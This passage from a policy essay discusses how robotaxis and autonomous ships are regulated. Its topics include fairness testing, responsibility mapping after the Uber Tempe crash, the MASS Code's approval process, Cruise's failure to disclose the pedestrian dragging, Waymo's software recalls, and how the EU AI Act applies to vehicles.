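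The company would then need evidence for each group. Suppose its tests show that the software detects walking adults at 60 metres in low sun, but wheelchair users at only 35 metres. At 30 mph, with 0.3 seconds to react and braking at 7 m/s², the taxi needs about 17 metres to stop, so both groups seem safe on a dry road. On a wet road with half the grip, it needs about 30 metres, which leaves wheelchair users a margin of only 5 metres. That casts doubt on the claim that the risk is fairly shared, even though the taxis may still kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company could improve the software, lower the taxis' speed in the wet or keep them in the depot at dusk when it rains.

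The method can't determine how large a difference is unfair. Two honest reviewers could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a margin of 5 metres is enough. A company could also fill in every branch with agreeable language without consulting anyone who uses a wheelchair. But the method does make disagreements about fairness visible before the taxis are on the road, when changing them is still fairly cheap.

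### Can each person do what the argument assumes?

Safety cases often depend on someone doing a job, such as watching the road, checking a sensor or recalling the fleet. Ryan and colleagues developed a way to test these assumptions using a model that links each duty to an actor, the tasks it involves and the resources the actor needs. Reviewers go through the links with prompts adapted from research on human error. They ask whether a duty is unassigned, duplicated or not communicated, and what would happen if someone did a task late or not at all.

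They tried the method on the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe and on software that predicts complications in patients with diabetes. A much simplified version for Tempe, based on the findings of the American accident investigators, might look like this:

| Duty | Actor | Did the actor have the means? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road and brake if the software fails | Operator | Partly. She had a working brake, but nobody to share the monitoring and almost no warning |
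| Notice when operators stop paying attention | Uber's managers | Yes, but their oversight was ineffective |
| Brake to soften a crash that is already unavoidable | Left to the operator | No. She couldn't react in the 1.2 seconds that remained unless she was already watching |
| Manage the safety of the whole test programme | Unclear, since Uber had no separate safety division | No |

If Uber had drawn up such a table before the crash, the third row should have led it to stop the tests. The company had given a human a task that took longer than the time available, and had programmed the car not to do it. Uber would also have had to change the first row when it cut the number of operators from two to one, and explain how one person could do the work of both.

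The method is limited because, as Ryan and colleagues concede, nobody can record every decision by every supplier, developer and manager. A company could also misuse it by giving unpleasant duties to junior staff and keeping their signatures as proof. The question about means is the best protection against this, because it exposes duties that nobody could fulfil. Some philosophers think gaps in responsibility could be welcome because they spare people unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues reply that clear duties protect people better, since an engineer who can show that she did her job carefully is harder to blame for failures in somebody else's work.

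### How a flag state approves a ship

For an autonomous ship, the MASS Code recommends an approval process with five steps, which may overlap:

1. The applicant develops a preliminary design and describes how the ship will operate.
2. The flag state approves the preliminary design and a plan for testing it.
3. The applicant tests the ship's systems, usually in simulation as well, and then the whole ship.
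4. The flag state gives final approval.
5. The ship goes into service, under any conditions the flag state has set.

The flag state and the applicant agree on the criteria in advance. During the third step, the flag state may issue provisional certificates that let the ship start work in a specified area for a specified period. The individual systems must already have passed their tests. The applicant should also add further protection, such as operating the ship differently from the way planned for the finished ship, for example with a crew on board.

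Approval doesn't last if the ship or its operation changes. An update that might affect any software's stability can require a new survey. If a remote operations centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval.

A risk assessment supports each step. It should cover fires, cyberattacks, software failures and broken components, as well as faults that arise only when working parts interact. Assessors should consider both single failures and events that affect several systems at once, such as a power cut that disables the radar and the satellite link. Protection should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is greater.

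Under paragraph 7.1, the assessment should address risks to "persons on board, the environment, and the safety of the MASS". Its weakness is that it leaves out people on other ships, who are most at risk from a ship with nobody aboard. Other parts of the Code do cover other ships. For example, fallback states should avoid harming them, and one of the Code's aims is for all ships to coexist safely. A conscientious assessor would therefore consider people on other vessels, such as fishing boats, but paragraph 7.1 should have named them.

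The omission matters because removing the crew changes what "as safe as a conventional ship" means. Suppose 100 conventional cargo ships lose five of their own crew a year and kill one person on other vessels, while 100 crewless replacements kill three people a year on other vessels. The replacements halve the total number of deaths but triple the risk to people on other vessels. A flag state would approve them if it compared only total deaths but not if it compared the risk to outsiders, and the Code doesn't specify which comparison to make.

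A flag state could hardly make either comparison from experience yet. There are few autonomous ships, and there seems to be no public record of their voyages and accidents comparable to the American data on robotaxis. The rule used for road deaths can also be used to estimate how long building such a record would take. If conventional ships of some type had one serious collision per 100 years of service, a flag state would need 300 ship-years without a serious collision from a crewless type to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse. A fleet of ten ships would need 30 years to accumulate that much service.

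Flag states will therefore have to rely on simulations, sea trials and argument. A simulator can put a ship through thousands of crossings in a week, including difficult ones with a ferry on one side and a coaster on the other, but it contains only the kinds of boat and behaviour that someone has programmed. A small wooden boat with no radio and a dim light may be missing from the simulator for the same reason that the ship's software fails to recognise it. Sea trials under a provisional certificate can reveal such errors because they take place among real fishing boats. Under the Code, applicants are asked to identify the relevant stakeholders early. A flag state could reasonably insist that these include the local fishing crews, who know which boats go out without lights and will share the water with the ship during trials.

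## What can regulators require beyond liability?

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a driverless Waymo going round a stopped school bus. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing its buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt, but that was partly luck. Liability law deals with harm that has already happened, so nobody had an injury claim.

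People with a claim often need evidence that only the company holds. The public learned about the school bus incidents from a television station and a school district. The federal regulator, NHTSA, thought earlier incidents were likely, given how far Waymo's cars had driven, but it had to ask Waymo for a list.

Liability can give a company a financial reason to hide an error. Suppose the error will cost the company $10 million in compensation if the victim finds out, and the company estimates a one in four chance of that happening if it stays silent. Silence then costs it $2.5 million on average. A fine for concealment, paid on top of the compensation, would have to exceed $30 million to make disclosure cheaper, because the company would pay it only one time in four.

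### Keeping a record

Without a record, a family can't get a proper explanation of what a machine did. This is why IMO's MASS Code provides for 30-day logs, which investigators can ask to see. Data stored on board should also be protected during an accident and retrievable afterwards. Every autonomous ship should carry a voyage data recorder, the marine equivalent of an aircraft's black box. These records can also protect staff, such as a remote operator who needs to prove they had only 20 seconds' warning of a collision.

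A thirty-day minimum for keeping logs is probably enough after a collision, when investigators ask for the data at once, but it is short for near misses. NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions about the school buses roughly two months after the Atlanta video aired. If a shipowner kept logs for only thirty days, the record of a dangerously close pass would probably be gone by the time a fishing crew reported it six weeks later.

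UN Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a recorder that stores events such as the system's activation and its requests for the driver to take over. These records help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the software made an error such as classifying a person as a road sign.

### Looking for causes before blame

People speak more freely to an investigator who isn't building a case against them. The IMO's binding Casualty Investigation Code requires states to investigate the most serious accidents at sea in order to prevent others, not to apportion blame. In the United States, people suing for damages may not use the NTSB's accident report as evidence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate self-driving incidents without establishing blame or liability.

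Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. The NTSB can only recommend changes, so Waymo could ignore its findings. NHTSA can order a recall, which gives Waymo a reason to be guarded in what it tells the agency. Having both agencies investigate seems better than having either do so alone. Prosecutors can still collect their own evidence, as they did in Tempe, so this arrangement doesn't shield a negligent manager.

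Investigators first have to hear about an incident. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, but that doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Crash counts also mean little without mileage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) gives 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California by 19 November, 536 of them involving Waymo's. Waymo also does most of the driverless driving there, so these counts alone don't show whether its cars crash more often per mile. A reporting rule should therefore cover serious traffic violations and near misses, and require every company to publish its mileage.

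### Cruise and the duty of candour

The October 2023 crash described earlier, in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, led to the clearest case of a company failing to tell regulators what they needed to know. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for the company. Cruise's staff showed officials a video of the crash, or tried to, but didn't mention the dragging. They were relying on the video to show it, but connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA.

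California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. That December Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis.

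The two payments come to $2 million, far less than the fine needed in the earlier calculation. Losing permission to drive hurt Cruise much more, and a regulator can impose that penalty within weeks.

A duty of candour has to require companies to volunteer the most important facts as well as to tell the truth, because officials depend on the company to point these out when deciding whether a fleet may stay on the road. One sentence about the dragging would have been enough. More than 100 people knew about it and nobody told the officials, perhaps because each assumed it was somebody else's job. A regulator could require a named executive to certify that an accident report is complete, so that at least one person has a reason to ask what is missing.

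Companies know that their reputation depends on being open about safety. In November 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent about safety, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. She also called the school bus incident in Atlanta an "edge case" (a rare situation). A few weeks later, NPR reported the 19 cases in Austin.

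### Checking the software again after an update

If a company replaces its software after getting approval, nobody outside the company has assessed the version the public is now exposed to. Under the MASS Code, when a ship's hardware, software or management changes, its owner should re-evaluate how the ship is meant to operate and repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to have a system for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects the vehicle's approval.

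American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes if it finds a defect. A recall of a driverless taxi usually means that the company sends new software to the fleet. Waymo's recent recalls show how well this works:

| Recall | Problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Most known violations came after the update |
| April 2026 | Failing to stop at flooded roads | The whole fleet had an interim update on the day of the first incident |
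| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | Three cars entered another one on 5 November |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November |
| November 2026 | Responding badly to officers directing traffic | Waymo had completed the update before it filed the recall |

NHTSA is now examining whether the school bus update worked in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that at least 13 cases led to the June recall, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual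 traffic control* describes the two November recalls. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed lanes. The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer.

Regulators should not have to approve every update in advance. When an empty Waymo entered a flooded road on 20 April, the company restricted the whole fleet that day and started the recall four days later, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. Waiting for a regulator could have left other cars driving into floodwater. But the school bus update needed an outside check that it didn't get in time.

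A better rule would let a company restrict its cars immediately but require evidence before it lifts the restriction. California's DMV is now doing roughly this by banning Waymo's cars from freeways until the company provides evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban remains because construction zone incidents in November came despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Even an update that looks cautious may need checking afterwards, since a car that stops more often can block an ambulance.

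### Honest names for driver assistance

A driver can't supervise a car properly if its maker has led her to think it drives itself. California law forbids carmakers to name or market a driver-assistance feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous. The state's DMV pursued Tesla over "Autopilot", and Tesla avoided a licence suspension by dropping misleading uses of the term in its marketing, according to a Fox Business headline. Britain's marketing rules, described earlier, have the same aim.

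Rules on how manufacturers describe their systems are cheap and hard to object to, but they probably achieve less than their supporters hope, because an owner learns what her car can do mainly by driving it. After the car has gone 5,000 miles without a mistake, she may stop watching the road, whatever the brochure called the system.

### Who may supervise from a distance

People in small boats can't check who is supervising the cargo ship heading towards them, so the state has to check for them. The MASS Code's qualifications for remote operators build on those for seafarers. Remote operators should also help to test a system in realistic conditions before it is certified, and practise handling emergencies with any crew on board.

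Britain's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* expects managers in a remote operations centre to recognise when an automated system has exceeded safe limits, and to act. It also expects them to understand the ethical implications of automation and who is legally accountable. But the criteria for assessing this knowledge cover only whether they consider human factors and use automated systems appropriately. An examiner could pass a candidate who had never thought about the ethics. It would be easy to add a practical question, such as what she would do if her company gave her a fourth ship to supervise during a storm.

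Driverless taxis need enough staff too. Since July 2026, Californian law has required a two-way voice link to remote operators and an emergency hotline, according to the National Law Review. A company must also be able to move its cars out of an area within two minutes when the police ask. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, gave as the reason that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive a stranded taxi away.

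### A say for everyone else on the road

Workers in freeway construction zones bear a risk from driverless taxis that they never chose, which is a good reason to consult them before the taxis arrive. In practice, they mostly get the chance to comment on proposed rules. In October 2026, NHTSA proposed standards for optional cyan lamps that would show when a car is driving itself. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that one member of the public, Maxim Vovenko, warned that drivers might cut in front of such a car because they expect it to yield. That objection is useful and engineers could test it, but only about 30 people had commented by 2 November.

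Baron reports that Dave Cortese, a Californian state senator, objected that local officials could not regulate robotaxis, which are the responsibility of two state agencies. Letting every town write its own driving rules would be unworkable, since a taxi may cross several towns in one trip. A state could instead require a company to consult the local fire service, schools and disabled residents before it starts operating, and to publish its answer to each concern they raise. At sea, the early discussions with stakeholders under the MASS Code could work the same way.

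### Rules for how driverless cars behave

The United States has no uniform way to assess how safely driverless cars drive. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a car must be able to do, and tests for each. The Office of Management and Budget lists the project at its earliest stage, with a request for public comment due in October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), an overview dated 19 November, covers a December workshop on automated driving but doesn't mention this request, so the request may be late. Morrison wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

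He also wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. That is fair to manufacturers, but it also makes designing a car for the test easier. Suppose a car handles ten construction zones chosen at random from real ones. By the statistical rule used earlier for road deaths, it could still fail in one zone out of four. If the manufacturer knows the ten layouts in advance, the result is even weaker evidence. NHTSA could vary the layouts and keep some secret, though manufacturers would then have less certainty.

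The agency is also removing requirements. In June it proposed to let cars without manual controls omit the brake pedal, provided they meet the same stopping distances. This seems sensible, because a passenger might press the pedal by accident. On the same day it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme on safety and transparency, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The withdrawal is harder to defend while the tests meant to show that the cars drive safely are still years away.

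The United Nations has been working on a global regulation for automated driving systems, which would cover much more than the lane keeping in Regulation 157. Its working party GRVA approved a draft in January 2026. The draft combines a safety case with tests, audits of the manufacturer, and monitoring of cars in use. GRVA's parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, was due to vote on it in June. If the vote was in favour, governments would have six months to object, so the regulation could enter into force only around January 2027. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement under which such regulations bind countries, and would have to write its own rule.

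### How the EU's AI Act reaches cars and ships

On a first reading, the EU's AI Act seems to impose many of these duties on autonomous cars and ships. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems have to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. But under Article 2 of the Act, most of its provisions don't apply directly to high-risk systems in motor vehicles that need type approval, or in marine equipment covered by EU law. (Type approval means that an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer sells it.)

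The Act affects these products indirectly. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under the existing laws on vehicles and marine equipment, it has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. A carmaker therefore deals mainly with the type-approval authority. "Take into account" is a weaker obligation than "apply", so how much the Act affects a car depends on the rules the Commission writes.

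The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, with those for AI in regulated products now due to apply in August 2028. The amendments don't appear to have brought cars or marine equipment directly under those duties. Leaving them out avoids requiring two sets of approvals for the same braking system. It may also leave a gap for ships, because EU marine equipment law covers only equipment that international rules require flag states to approve, and the international code for autonomous ships is still voluntary.

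### Cost, secrecy and people who can't act in time

Keeping all the sensor data would be very expensive. If 3,000 taxis each recorded a terabyte an hour for 15 hours a day, 30 days' data would come to 1.35 million terabytes. A company could keep a compact log of decisions and save the full sensor data only around hard braking or a collision. But a car that illegally passes a school bus without detecting a problem doesn't brake hard, so it would discard the data that investigators need. Companies should also have to save data when someone outside the company complains.

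Fixed costs are hardest for small operators to bear. The IMO asks governments to apply the MASS Code to ships under 500 gross tonnage only "as far as practicable", and most crewless vessels in use today are small. This leniency is reasonable for a slow survey boat far from shore, but less so in a crowded harbour, where even a small vessel can sink a dinghy.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In 2022 Waymo persuaded a California court to block the release of parts of its permit application, which reportedly covered how it handles certain emergencies. Such details might help competitors, but they might also help firefighters who have to deal with Waymo's cars. Regulators can see the whole file and publish a summary, as long as they have the expertise to find what matters in it. Thieme and colleagues report that experts at earlier workshops wanted companies to share the results of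 safety checks openly with regulators and the public. Test results, mileage and known failures reveal much less about how the software works than its code does, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold them.

The most serious objection is to rules that require human oversight. Assigning a person to monitor the system can satisfy such a rule, even if she gets 20 seconds' warning and needs two minutes to understand the situation. She then makes nobody safer, but she can be blamed for an accident she had no time to prevent.

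Under the MASS Code, remote operators should always be able to take over, but paragraph 14.2.2.2 also says that nobody should give them a task they can't carry out safely from the remote operations centre. A flag state could apply this paragraph by asking the company to measure how long operators need to take over when they are tired and supervising several ships at once. If they need two minutes and the system can guarantee only 20 seconds' warning, the state shouldn't count them as protection against a collision. The company would then have to slow the ship down until there is enough time, keep a crew on board, or show that the software can avoid the collision without help.
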